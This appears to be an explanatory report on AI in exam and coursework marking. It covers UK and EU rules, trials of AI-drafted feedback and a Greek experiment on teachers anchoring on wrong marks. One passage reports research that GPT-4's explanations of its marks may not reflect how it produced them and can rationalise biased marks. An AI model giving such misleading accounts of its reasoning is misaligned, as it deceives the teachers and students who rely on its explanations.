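Ofqual wants exam boards to explore AI as a check on human marking. Suppose an examiner gives an answer 14 out of 20 and an AI tool gives it 8. The board could use the gap as a reason to send the answer to a senior examiner. If the AI was wrong, the student keeps the 14 and the board has spent a few extra minutes. If the AI had been the sole marker, the student would have got 8. This is why Williamson asks for stronger evidence as AI gains more influence over the final result. The check still misses any mistake that both the examiner and the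 AI make, just as a comparison between two AI models misses the mistakes they share.

In Ofqual's blog post *Using AI in marking* (2026), two of the regulator's staff called AI promising for this kind of checking and for training new markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

### Why agreement with human marks isn't enough

In a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson explains why an AI tool could agree closely with examiners and still be unfit to replace them.

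One concern is validity, or whether marks reflect what the assessment is supposed to measure. Human markers and machines can produce highly correlated marks while responding to different features of the work. For example, if the longer essays in a set of history essays are usually better, a tool that gives higher marks for length will match the examiners' marks on most of them, but it will undermark a student who makes an excellent argument in two pages. Once students learn that length raises their marks, they will also start padding their essays, which will weaken the agreement with examiners that justified using the tool.

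Ofqual's rules also require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's work, which is hard to demonstrate when a language model does the marking. Williamson points out that, without further investigation, nobody could tell whether a tool had based its mark on only the first half of an answer. A teacher could run a crude test by deleting the second half of a few good essays and checking whether the marks fall, but that wouldn't show which parts of the next essay the tool had used.

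To check whether the tool's mark is right, a teacher has to read the student's work, even if the tool explains its mark. Research that Williamson cites found that GPT-4's explanations of its marks might not reflect how it had produced them, and could rationalise a mark that came from a biased feature of the text. A teacher who reads only the explanation is therefore checking only whether it is plausible.

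Average agreement can also hide bias. If a tool marks 90 per cent of students perfectly and the other 10 per cent five marks too low, its average error is only half a mark, even if those 10 per cent all share a first language or an ethnic background. In one study in the working paper, Johnson and Zhang found that GPT-4o was better at predicting the ethnicity of an essay's writer than at predicting the essay's score. The features that revealed ethnicity also seemed to be connected with unfair marking, but the researchers couldn't identify them. GPT-4o is an old model, and the study gave it no sample answers, so the result may not hold for current tools. It still shows why an exam board would need to check errors separately for different groups of students.

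The paper leaves open how much human involvement would be enough for accountability. This question would arise, for example, if an AI tool were the first marker for an exam taken by 10,000 students.

| Human involvement | Scripts a person reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second marker for every script | 10,000 | Much of the saving in time disappears |
| A second marker for one script in ten | 1,000 | Nobody sees most of the individual errors |
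| Experts who monitor the statistics | Possibly none | A normal-looking average can hide wrong marks |

All of these could be described as "human oversight". The second and third look unacceptable under the current ban, since the AI alone would determine most students' marks. If Ofqual relaxed the ban, it would have to decide which to allow. Williamson calls this a key regulatory question but doesn't answer it.

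### What a school must do

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the main exam boards, sets more specific rules for coursework and other assessments that schools mark themselves. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025, version effective from 30 April) allows a school to let teachers use AI tools to help with marking once it has considered data privacy. A human assessor must then "review all the work in its entirety" and decide what mark it warrants, regardless of what the tool produced, and remains responsible for that mark.

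The rule requires more than a person's approval of the result. Suppose an AI tool suggests 24 out of 40 for two geography projects. One teacher reads the tool's summary, finds it convincing and enters 24. Her colleague reads the whole of the other project, decides that it deserves 24 and enters that mark. Both teachers have "kept the final grade", but only the colleague has followed the rule. Because the two marks are identical, a school that wants to show it has complied needs some record of how each teacher reached hers.

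In its section on marking, JCQ says that if a student has openly used AI in the work and this affected the mark, the assessor should keep clear records in case of an internal appeal or a check by the exam board. The section sets no equivalent duty for teachers to record their own use of AI. This is odd, because a student can dispute a mark over either use of AI. Schools would be sensible to keep both kinds of record.

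The requirement to read everything also limits how much time an AI tool can save on coursework. The tool can draft comments or flag passages for the teacher to reread, but it can't replace her own reading.

### University rules

Universities in the UK set their own marking rules. The London School of Economics (LSE) permits AI-assisted marking, in which staff use AI but make every decision, but bans AI-generated marking, in which the system produces marks or feedback with little or no human involvement (Gordon and Walker, 2025, *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback*). The ban exempts multiple-choice tests and similar formats that computers already marked. LSE approved the guidance in November 2025 for a pilot year that excludes dissertations.

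In one of the examples, a lecturer has more than 100 essays to mark in two weeks. He reads each one, notes which criteria it meets and roughly how well, and gives those notes to Microsoft's Copilot along with the rubric. Copilot drafts the comments, and he edits them. Because Copilot never receives the essay, it can't mark it wrongly, but it also can't spot a paragraph that he missed.

This is almost the reverse of FeedbackWriter, where the AI reads the essay first and a teaching assistant reviews its draft. The difference comes partly from privacy rules. LSE staff may not upload student work to an AI tool without explicit permission. King's College London has a similar restriction in *King's guidance on generative AI for teaching, assessment and feedback*, which came out of the same collaboration between universities. A lecturer at either university who wanted to use the marking prompts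 in earlier sections would need to get consent first.

LSE is stricter than Ofqual about using AI to check human marks. Gordon and Walker don't allow AI to replace a second marker or moderator "in any capacity", whereas Ofqual sees checking human marks as one of AI's most promising uses. However, a course leader at LSE may use AI to look for patterns in the markers' anonymised comments before a moderation meeting, provided that people make all the decisions at the meeting.

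The guidance's central safeguard has a loophole that JCQ's wording does not. Staff should do the primary reading and assessment of student work "except in specific circumstances", but the document doesn't define those circumstances, so a lecturer under pressure could decide that a two-week deadline is one of them.

### New Zealand and the European Union

New Zealand already uses AI in national assessment, and some teachers are unhappy about it. The Otago Daily Times article *AI should assist teachers, not replace them* reports a union's warning about the risks of AI marking. The union's principle seems similar to Ofqual's, but "assist" is as vague as "oversight". A government could say that a tool assists teachers even if it marks every script and teachers check only a few. JCQ's rule is harder to interpret loosely because it specifies what the person has to read.

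The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the suppliers of AI tools and the schools that use them. It classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, even when the results only steer a student's further learning. A marking tool that a school in France or Ireland uses only for practice work may therefore still be subject to these duties. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can override them and stay aware of the temptation to rely on them too much. Schools must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Unlike JCQ, the Act doesn't require a person to mark every piece of work.

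The Act, which the EU passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so schools and suppliers should check which date applies to their tool.

### The case for more automation

The best argument for relaxing England's rule is that human marking is often unreliable. The e-Assessment Association, a membership body for people who work in digital assessment, makes this case in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. Markers get tired and their standards drift, which is why exam boards use double marking, moderation and statistical checks. The association thinks AI should be judged on whether it makes the whole process more accurate and fairer, not on whether it is perfect.

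It is fair to ask for that comparison, given how much experienced examiners disagreed in the psychology experiment described in the first section. A student whose essay went to the harshest of them would gain little from knowing that a human had decided the mark. AI could also save teachers a lot of work. In *Ofqual boss*, Bauckham (2026), the head of Ofqual, acknowledged its appeal to teachers facing huge amounts of marking, though he doesn't expect it to take over exam marking soon.

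The association's main example is a project in which an AI system marked responses, sent those where its confidence was low to a person, and kept a record of every decision. The AI agreed with moderated human marks on more than 91 per cent of responses. At that rate, 20,000 responses would produce up to 1,800 disagreements, and the association doesn't report how large the errors were or how many the referrals caught. Referral catches errors only if the AI's confidence is low when its mark is wrong. Williamson warns that the confidence levels language models output are not always reliable, so an exam board would need people to re-mark a random sample of the high-confidence responses too.

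Some philosophers also think critics hold AI to a double standard on transparency. Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument Williamson discusses, accept that neural networks are opaque but say human minds are too. An examiner can give reasons for awarding 14 out of 20, but she can't fully describe what happened in her brain, and her reasons may be rationalisations.

Maclure replies that this argument compares AI with a person working alone, when important human decisions are made within institutions built to limit individual error. Examiners train together, mark to a shared standard and have their work monitored. Adams adds that people understand each other's decisions through shared social norms, which makes a human marker easier to understand than an AI one.

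Maclure's reply explains why one examiner's bad day doesn't justify lower standards for AI. It doesn't rule out an exam board building similar protections around an AI marker, which is roughly what the e-Assessment Association proposes. The argument therefore supports demanding evidence about the whole system, for the particular exam and students involved, but not a permanent ban. Williamson similarly accepts that there could be a principled case for AI marks in high-stakes exams under the right conditions, but finds that current evidence doesn't support a general case.

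Replacing examiners with AI could also do harm that a study of accuracy would not measure. Many examiners are practising teachers, who use what they learn from marking in their classrooms. If exam boards stopped employing them, fewer people would have the experience to notice when the AI was wrong, so the human oversight that made automation acceptable could get worse over time. Students also currently expect an expert to judge their exams. Williamson cites the strong reactions when England changed its grading arrangements during the Covid pandemic as a warning about breaking that expectation.

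### A disputed mark

This invented case shows which records a teacher would need. A student hands in a history essay for her A-level coursework, marked out of 40. The school allows AI tools and has dealt with data privacy. The AI tool suggests 24, with the comment that the essay "does not evaluate historians' interpretations". The teacher enters 25. The student thinks the essay deserves about 30 and asks the school to review the mark before it goes to the exam board.

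The school gives a clean copy to another history teacher, who doesn't know either mark. He gives it 30. Two competent markers can differ by five marks on an essay, so this doesn't prove that the first teacher was wrong. The school has to look at both teachers' reasons.

Suppose the first teacher's only note is "limited evaluation of interpretations", which is close to the tool's wording and doesn't refer to any particular passage. The reviewer finds two paragraphs on page 6 that compare historians and explain why one is more convincing. The teacher can't show that she considered or even read them. The school should raise the mark, then check every other essay that received the same comment from the tool.

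Now suppose she had taken perhaps a minute to write her own note before opening the AI's output: "25. Page 6 compares two historians but accepts one of them without testing his evidence." The reviewer might still disagree, but she and the reviewer would be arguing about whether page 6 meets the criterion, and the original mark could reasonably stand.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
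| A clean copy of the essay and the mark scheme | What a new marker should judge |
| The teacher's own mark and reasons, with page references and the time | Whether she reached a judgement herself |
| The AI's mark and comments in full | Whether she repeated one of its mistakes |
| The prompt, the model's full name and the date | Whether the same fault could affect other students |
| The final mark, with a reason for any change | Why she moved towards or away from the AI's mark |
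| What the school told students, and any consent | Whether it was entitled to use the tool on their work |

Running the essay through the tool again wouldn't replace these records, because the tool could give a different mark. A time-stamped note can show that a teacher decided on a mark before she opened the AI's, but not how carefully she read the essay.

At a university, the same dispute could be almost entirely about procedure. Under the LSE guidance, students can't challenge academic judgement where staff have used AI-assisted feedback appropriately, so a student with a 58 couldn't appeal on the grounds that her essay deserved a 64. She could, however, argue that the lecturer had let Copilot choose the mark, because the university bans AI-generated marking. The lecturer would find that hard to disprove without a record of his own judgement.

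## Does a teacher's review of AI drafts improve the feedback students receive?

A teacher's review probably improves the feedback when the drafts contain mistakes that the teacher can spot, but researchers have rarely tested this directly. Most trials compare teachers who have AI drafts with teachers who don't. These trials show that the drafts can help teachers give more and better feedback, but not whether the teachers improve the drafts.

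### How the FeedbackWriter trial worked

Lu and colleagues ran the best-documented trial, the FeedbackWriter trial, at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025. It took place in an economics course with 354 students in 11 sections, each with its own teaching assistant. For each of two assignments, students submitted a first draft, received comments and handed in a revised version for a grade.

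The researchers randomly chose which assistants and their sections would use FeedbackWriter for the first assignment, and the groups swapped for the second. The assistants working without AI had a matching screen, the same rubrics and the same bank of comments from earlier semesters, so the AI's suggestions were the main difference. The assistants marked 1,366 essays, 703 of them with AI.

For each criterion, FeedbackWriter showed the assistant the AI's verdict, the AI's draft comment and a comment from the bank. If she reversed the verdict, the AI's comment switched between praise and a hint about what was missing. The researchers left the comment boxes empty partly to discourage assistants from relying too much on the AI. If the boxes had been pre-filled, an assistant could have sent every AI comment without reading it.

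### Better revisions, but no better test scores

Students improved more when their assistants had AI suggestions. Their average essay score rose from 47 per cent on the first draft to 69 per cent on the final one, compared with a rise from 50 to 67 per cent without AI. After adjusting for the first draft, the assignment, and differences between students and between assistants, the researchers estimated the benefit at 5 percentage points, or about two more criteria met.

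This is the half a standard deviation mentioned earlier, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. The figure depends on how the scores were adjusted. Without adjustment, the average improvements differed by about 6 points, with a standard deviation of 16, which gives an effect closer to 0.4 standard deviations. Either would be a useful gain from one round of comments.

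The benefit didn't carry over to a test, however. Students could take an extra-credit quiz on the same economics the day after the final draft was due. Those who had received AI-assisted comments averaged 59 per cent and the others 56 per cent, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. Lu and colleagues suggest that revising one essay gives students too little practice with each idea. Some students may also have fixed the sentence a comment pointed to without understanding what was wrong with it.

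The AI didn't save the assistants time either, but they wrote much more feedback with it. On first drafts, they averaged 10.5 comments instead of 6.6 on the first assignment, and 15.1 instead of 7.5 on the second. The comments were also more likely to give the student something specific to do. Some of the benefit may therefore have come simply from students receiving more feedback.

### Weaknesses in the trial

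GPT-4o, the model behind the suggestions, also scored the essays. The researchers used its scores instead of the assistants' grades because the grades varied too much between assistants. To check the scores, an expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 essays against 35 criteria each, and the model's judgements matched the expert's 85 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well.

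Random scoring errors would only make a real benefit harder to detect. The bigger risk is that the model made the same mistakes when it scored the essays as when it wrote the comments. For example, the instructors wanted students to describe almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption", but the AI often accepted just "substitutes". If an assistant working without AI got her students to add the missing words, the model might give them no credit. If the AI's comments led students to add something the course didn't require, those students could gain marks for it. The expert's check produced one accuracy figure for all the essays, so it can't show whether the scoring favoured the AI group. Human markers could settle this by rescoring the essays without knowing which had received AI-assisted comments.

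The number of assistants is also small. The researchers randomised 11 sections rather than 354 individual students, so one unusually good assistant affected about 32 students. Swapping helps because it lets the researchers compare each assistant's work with and without AI. But if the tool helped one or two assistants much more than the others, they could still account for much of the average gain.

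Finally, the trial had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show that AI can't replace instructors. University of Michigan Engineering makes that claim in the title of its announcement of the results, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026). Lu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of an AI-only group and call for a direct comparison.

### What the assistants changed

The software's logs show that the assistants kept 88.7 per cent of the AI's verdicts and reversed the rest. About half of the comments they sent began as AI suggestions, and another 22 per cent came from the bank. They edited about 18 per cent of the suggestions they inserted.

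Many of the edits look like improvements. When a student wrote only "substitutes", one assistant added "What kind of substitutes are they?" to the AI's comment. Without that question, the student might have thought the essay already met the criterion. When students misunderstood a whole concept, assistants replaced several narrow comments with one that explained the underlying problem. They also cut explanations they thought busy students would skip.

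This editing may not be what helped students, because the benefit grew with the number of AI suggestions assistants used. For each AI comment an assistant inserted about a missing criterion, the final draft scored about half a percentage point higher. Extra comments assistants wrote themselves had a smaller association with the score, and that association could be due to chance.

But choosing a suggestion is also a form of review. An assistant who inserts four good comments and ignores two bad ones has improved the feedback without editing any of the comments. The logs don't show how much of the feedback's quality comes from the AI's suggestions and how much from the assistant's skill in choosing among them. They also don't show how many of the reversed verdicts were right.

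### When comments are optional

The Michigan assistants had to comment on every essay, but in many courses comments are optional and most students don't get any. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, tested whether AI drafts would change that. They ran the experiment in autumn 2025 in an advanced machine-learning course at Princeton, with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students.

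An assistant graded each answer and then clicked "Done Grading". For a random half of the answers, a draft comment from OpenAI's o4-mini then appeared, which she could use, edit or ignore. For the others, she saw only a message without a draft. Since she had already chosen the grade, the draft couldn't influence it. The same assistant graded every answer to a given question, with and without drafts, so differences between assistants couldn't explain the results.

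Across 2,828 answers, the drafts raised the share on which assistants commented by 10.8 percentage points, from about 22 per cent to about 32. Students rated the comments about equally useful, at 3.48 out of 5 with drafts and 3.47 without, though only 468 comments received a rating. Course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which assistants had seen a draft. They preferred the comment from the group with drafts in 65 pairs and the other comment in four, and had no preference in 36. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason was that the preferred comment was more specific.

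The drafts also helped assistants check their grading. In 3.9 per cent of cases, they said after reading the draft that they would have given a lower grade. Several described going back to an answer and finding an error they had missed.

As in Michigan, the AI saved no time. Assistants spent about 10.6 seconds longer per answer at the comment stage when they had a draft, which would come to about four hours over the 1,410 answers with drafts. The share of comments in the draft group that made use of the draft fell from 60 per cent on the first homework to 34 per cent on the fourth. Commenting declined in both groups, although the gap between them remained. One assistant stopped reading the drafts towards the end of term to get the grading done.

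Mahinpei and colleagues didn't test a simple template or reminder, and they note that one might have had a similar effect. Some assistants also saved good drafts and reused them on other answers, possibly including answers in the group without drafts, so the experiment may understate the benefit. Like the Michigan trial, the experiment compares assistants using AI with assistants working alone. The students who gained most were probably those who would otherwise have received no comment, and even an unedited draft might have been better for them than nothing.

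### Some questions leave much more to correct

How much a review can improve a draft depends on how often the draft is wrong, which can vary greatly even within one piece of homework. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) took the hardest question from an assignment in a computer science course where students write mathematical proofs. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an AI system each marked 30 students' answers to its five parts. The table shows how often they chose the same rubric level for solution quality.

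| Part | The two assistants | AI and graduate assistant | AI and undergraduate assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| E | 93% | 33% | 33% |

A reviewer would have had almost nothing to correct on part A. On part E, she would have disagreed with the AI about two out of three answers, and the AI's marks were probably wrong, because the two assistants agreed with each other so often on that part. Parts C and D are harder to interpret because the assistants disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the answers.

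The AI often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's. The later parts built on the earlier ones, so the marker had to decide how much an early mistake should count in later parts. A teacher who checked the AI only on part A would have had no warning of how it marked part E. The model, o3-mini, is now old, and a current one might do better on the later parts.

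Thirteen other assistants then ranked the comments without knowing who had written them. Where both human markers had commented, the AI's comment came first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than any alternative, but it also came last in 23. The assistants liked its detail when an answer had serious errors and found it too long when the answer was mostly right. A reviewer could help a lot just by shortening or deleting comments on good work. The study compared AI alone with assistants alone, so it didn't test this. It also didn't measure what students learned.

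### Most drafts go out unchanged

Review can improve a comment only if the teacher changes it or decides not to send it. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) examined 1,349 AI drafts. The drafts came from Tutoria, a platform where 117 teachers commented on short answers from school and university students, many of them in Brazil. The teacher first marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the AI then drafted a comment to match that mark.

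Teachers sent 77.8 per cent of the AI drafts unchanged. Fifty-seven of the 117 teachers never edited a draft, though many of them may have seen only a few. When teachers did edit, they mostly shortened the text, from an average of 48 words to 41, and kept the meaning. A few changes were more serious. For example, one teacher replaced a message that began "Congratulations!" with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer."

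When a teacher sends a draft unchanged, the student gets exactly what the AI would have sent alone, which limits how much review can improve the average comment. If editing makes a comment half a point more useful on a five-point scale, and teachers edit 22 per cent of the drafts, the average comment improves by only 0.11 points. Review could still matter a great deal to a student whose teacher corrects a draft that praised a wrong answer, but this would be hard to see in an average.

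Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, appear to offer better evidence that the teacher's contribution matters. They studied 10,195 students at 120 schools using a Chinese writing platform where teachers screened AI suggestions before students saw them. Students took up 91.9 per cent of the suggestions that teachers had written or substantially changed, compared with 84.7 per cent of those that teachers had left much as the AI wrote them. The students couldn't see which suggestions teachers had written or changed.

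However, teachers probably wrote most of their suggestions from scratch rather than by correcting AI drafts. Those who started from an AI draft changed or added an average of 0.095 suggestions, while those who started without one wrote about four. The comparison is therefore closer to one between teacher-written and AI-written feedback than to one between edited and unedited drafts.

The measure of uptake is also indirect. Software counted a suggestion as taken up if it was close enough in meaning to the sentences the student had revised, so a suggestion that offered specific wording may have been more likely to count. Each suggestion taken up was associated with about the same improvement in the teacher's grade, whether it came from the teacher or the AI. Wang and colleagues found that grades rose by about 5 points out of 100 between drafts, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear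 how much students would have improved by revising on their own.

### AI alone against AI with a teacher

At least one study has made the comparison missing from the Michigan and Princeton trials. Pahi, Hawlader and colleagues, in *Enhancing active learning through collaboration between human teachers and generative AI*, had teaching assistants and AI give feedback on in-class exercises in two computer science courses. According to Mahinpei and colleagues, feedback from assistants working with AI was better than feedback from either alone. This is encouraging, but computing exercises usually have clearer right and wrong answers than essays do, so assistants may find the AI's mistakes more easily.

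Other studies of "hybrid" feedback don't necessarily test the effect of teacher review. Khojasteh, Soori and Javed (2025), in *Comparing teacher E-feedback, AI feedback, and hybrid feedback*, studied people learning to write in English. According to Borchers and colleagues' summary, students given hybrid feedback made greater gains in coherence and grammar than those given only teacher or only AI feedback. But the hybrid combined both kinds of feedback, so the extra feedback could explain the gain even if no teacher had corrected an AI comment.

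In *Human or AI?* (Khan, Liow and Ang, 2025), a study of design posters in Singapore, the hybrid score was the average of the AI's score and a teaching assistant's, so it didn't require anyone to check either one. When 33 schoolteachers saw the AI, assistant and hybrid scores without labels, they generally preferred the assistants' scores on six of ten posters.

Tutoring research has similar limits. Lu and colleagues cite two studies of school mathematics in which human and AI tutoring together worked better than AI tutoring alone, but people in such arrangements help pupils directly as well as approving drafts. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) comes closer to draft review. It reports a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools, in which expert tutors read every chat message that an AI drafted and revised it until they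 would have been happy to send it themselves. Pupils who received these messages solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils who chatted with human tutors alone. Unlike the Michigan quiz, this suggests a gain in learning, but no pupils chatted with the AI unsupervised, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' review contributed.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI feedback is consistently worse than a teacher's, which makes the need for review less clear. In *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, a randomised experiment with 70 graduate students, students revised their essays less after AI feedback than after a teacher's. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions than Educator Feedback* (2026) found that online participants learned equally well from AI and educators' feedback.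 However, the educators' comments in that study were fixed in advance, while the AI responded to each person.

The table sorts the main studies by what they compared. None of them compares a refined tool with an unrefined one.

| Study | Comparison | Does it test the review of AI drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, economics essays | Assistants with AI against assistants alone | No |
| Mahinpei and colleagues, optional comments | Assistants with AI against assistants alone | No |
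| The LearnLM Team, mathematics tutoring | Tutors with AI against tutors alone | No |
| Mahinpei and colleagues, proofs | AI alone against assistants alone | No |
| Wang and colleagues, school writing | Teachers' suggestions against the AI's | Only indirectly |
| Khojasteh and colleagues, English learners | Teacher, AI, and both kinds of feedback together | No |
| Pahi and colleagues, computing exercises | Assistants with AI against AI alone and assistants alone | Yes |

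Borchers and colleagues call for classroom experiments that compare edited and unedited AI feedback. In a simple version, teachers could review every draft as usual, and the software would randomly send either the original or the edited version of each draft they changed. Researchers would compare how well the two groups of students revised their work and how they did on a later test. Drafts that teachers left unchanged would be excluded because both versions would be identical. At Tutoria's editing rate, 1,000 drafts would yield about 220 drafts to compare.

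Teachers would reasonably refuse to let the software send a draft they knew was wrong, but excluding those drafts from a study would remove the cases where review matters most. Instead, the student could receive the teacher's corrected comment, and experts could compare it with the AI draft without knowing which was which.

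## Do teachers notice when the AI's mark is wrong?

Even with clear evidence that an AI mark is wrong, teachers may correct only part of the error. In an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, a checklist showed which of a student's answers were right, yet on average the teachers left about half of the error or more in place. This matters because, as Borchers and colleagues found on Tutoria, teachers send most AI drafts to students unchanged. A teacher may have agreed with an unchanged draft or barely checked it.

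### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring means being pulled towards a number you have already seen. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* describes the classic demonstration, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who had seen it stop at 65, even though everyone could see that the number was random. A companion paper with the same title cites a meta-analysis of 2,131 results that found a large average effect of 0.88 standard deviations.

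Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Unlike anchoring, it depends on believing that the machine is probably right.

Suppose a teacher working alone would give an essay 62, but an AI tool suggests 54. She might read the whole essay and settle on 58 because the suggestion makes 62 seem generous. This is anchoring, which a colleague's suggestion of 54 could also cause. Or she might assume that the tool has applied the mark scheme properly, skim the essay and approve the 54, which is automation bias. Either way, she approves a mark that is too low.

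Anchoring was a problem for marking long before AI. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* notes that two examiners agree more when the second knows how the first marked the exam. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the second examiner made good use of the first one's annotations or simply followed the first one's marks. One way to find out is to give people a mark known to be wrong and see how far they move away from it.

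### The Greek experiment

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 working teachers would notice a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a subject close to their own: mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek. The exercise had five parts. Teachers saw a list showing whether the student had got each part right, with a score of 5 out of 10 beside it.

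The score of 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh for the work some teachers saw, which had four correct parts and deserved 8. The other teachers saw work with one correct part, which deserved 2, so the score was too lenient. The researchers had chosen the score themselves, but they told each teacher, at random, that it came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teacher then entered the grade she thought the work deserved.

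The researchers measured how far that grade was from the correct one, in either direction. A teacher who followed the checklist would have a gap of 0, and one who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3.

| Suggested score | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Between 46 and 64 per cent of the three-point error remained in all four groups. Goulas and colleagues interpret this as strong anchoring on the suggested score, regardless of who had supposedly given it.

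The label made a further difference when the score was too harsh. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, the figure that press reports quote. Because the labels were assigned at random, the adjustment mainly removes chance differences between the groups, so both figures are reasonable estimates. The result held when the researchers left out extreme grades and when they moved the correct grade up or down by a point.

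The 22 per cent is the effect of the label, not the share of teachers who missed the error. On a 100-mark scale, that effect would be about 2 or 3 marks. The bigger problem for a school is that the wrong score influenced teachers at all. Those who believed it came from a colleague were still about 14 marks out.

The two scenarios match the two sides of the compression Corsi and colleagues found. If a teacher corrected only half of a 12-mark error on a First-class essay, its mark would still be 6 too low.

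### Is the difference between harsh and lenient errors real?

When the score was too lenient, the researchers found no clear difference between the labels. The adjusted estimate was 0.11 points in the AI's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 in its favour to 0.41 against it. That range includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so the result is too imprecise to show that the label made no difference.

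Goulas and colleagues report that a combined analysis found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases. However, a rough calculation from the two separate estimates, treating them as independent, suggests the difference could be due to chance. The experiment's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes 600 participants in two groups, one for each label, and doesn't mention harsh and lenient errors. The evidence that teachers defer more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague is therefore fairly good, but the contrast with lenient errors needs replicating.

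### Why would teachers defer to a harsh AI?

One explanation is that teachers see strictness as a sign of competence. After entering a grade, teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the first score on ability, fairness, good intent, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the score. The researchers calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh scores, and responsibility for about 47 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because each comes from a separate analysis and the ratings overlap.

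The ratings don't fit this explanation well, though. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, although the difference was smaller when the score was harsh. If teachers keep a harsh score because they think the marker is able, they should have deferred less to the AI than to the colleague. Teachers also gave their ratings after grading, so some may have rated the marker highly to justify a grade they had already left low.

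The survey shows that teachers who are sceptical of AI can still follow it. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for its ethical acceptability. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. A head teacher therefore can't assume that staff who dislike AI marking will check it carefully.

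The label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their technological skills highly, but no clear effect on their counterparts. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents this as one of the study's most striking findings. But a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The researchers urge caution because some of the ranges overlap, including those for age. The result is therefore not a sound basis for deciding who reviews AI marks.

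### How closely does this match real marking?

The task was much easier than real marking because teachers had a checklist showing what was right. The experiment therefore measured whether they would overrule a score more than whether they could find an error. Teachers marking a real history essay have no such checklist and must find the errors themselves, so they may leave more of them uncorrected.

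On the other hand, the teachers had little reason to be careful. The survey typically took about seven minutes, the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real student would receive the grade. A teacher marking her own class knows the students and may have to defend the mark to a parent. She also sees many marks from the same tool, so she could learn that it is too harsh or get used to approving its marks. Each teacher did only one exercise, so the experiment can't show which is more likely.

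The study also had no group that marked the work without a suggested score, so it can't show how much of the gap came from anchoring. Some teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10, or may give credit for effort. If teachers working alone would have given the weak exercise 3 on average, one point of the gap would be ordinary generosity. The missing group doesn't affect the comparison between labels, because both groups saw the same work.

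Experiments on other tasks have included a group that worked without AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells, and some of the people had advice from an AI that was wrong about one particular mix. They made more errors on that mix than the people without advice, while both groups sorted the other images almost perfectly. This supports the idea that a wrong suggestion can mislead people even when they could get the answer right alone, although sorting these images involves far less judgement than marking an essay.

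People can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Telling teachers to override AI marks more often would fix some errors but also replace some correct marks.

### Are harsh errors easier to catch?

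The teaching assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial seem at first to contradict the Greek result. They told Lu and colleagues that the AI was usually stricter than they were, and that they preferred this because over-strict judgements were easier to correct than over-generous ones. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

Lu and colleagues studied strict and generous errors by the same AI, while Goulas and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague making the same error. In the Greek experiment, teachers who saw the AI label came slightly closer to the correct grade when the score was harsh (1.58 points away) than when it was lenient (1.81). So harsh AI errors could be easier to correct than lenient ones, but still harder than harsh errors by a colleague. The harsh and lenient scores were given to different pieces of work, though, so the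 difference could have other causes.

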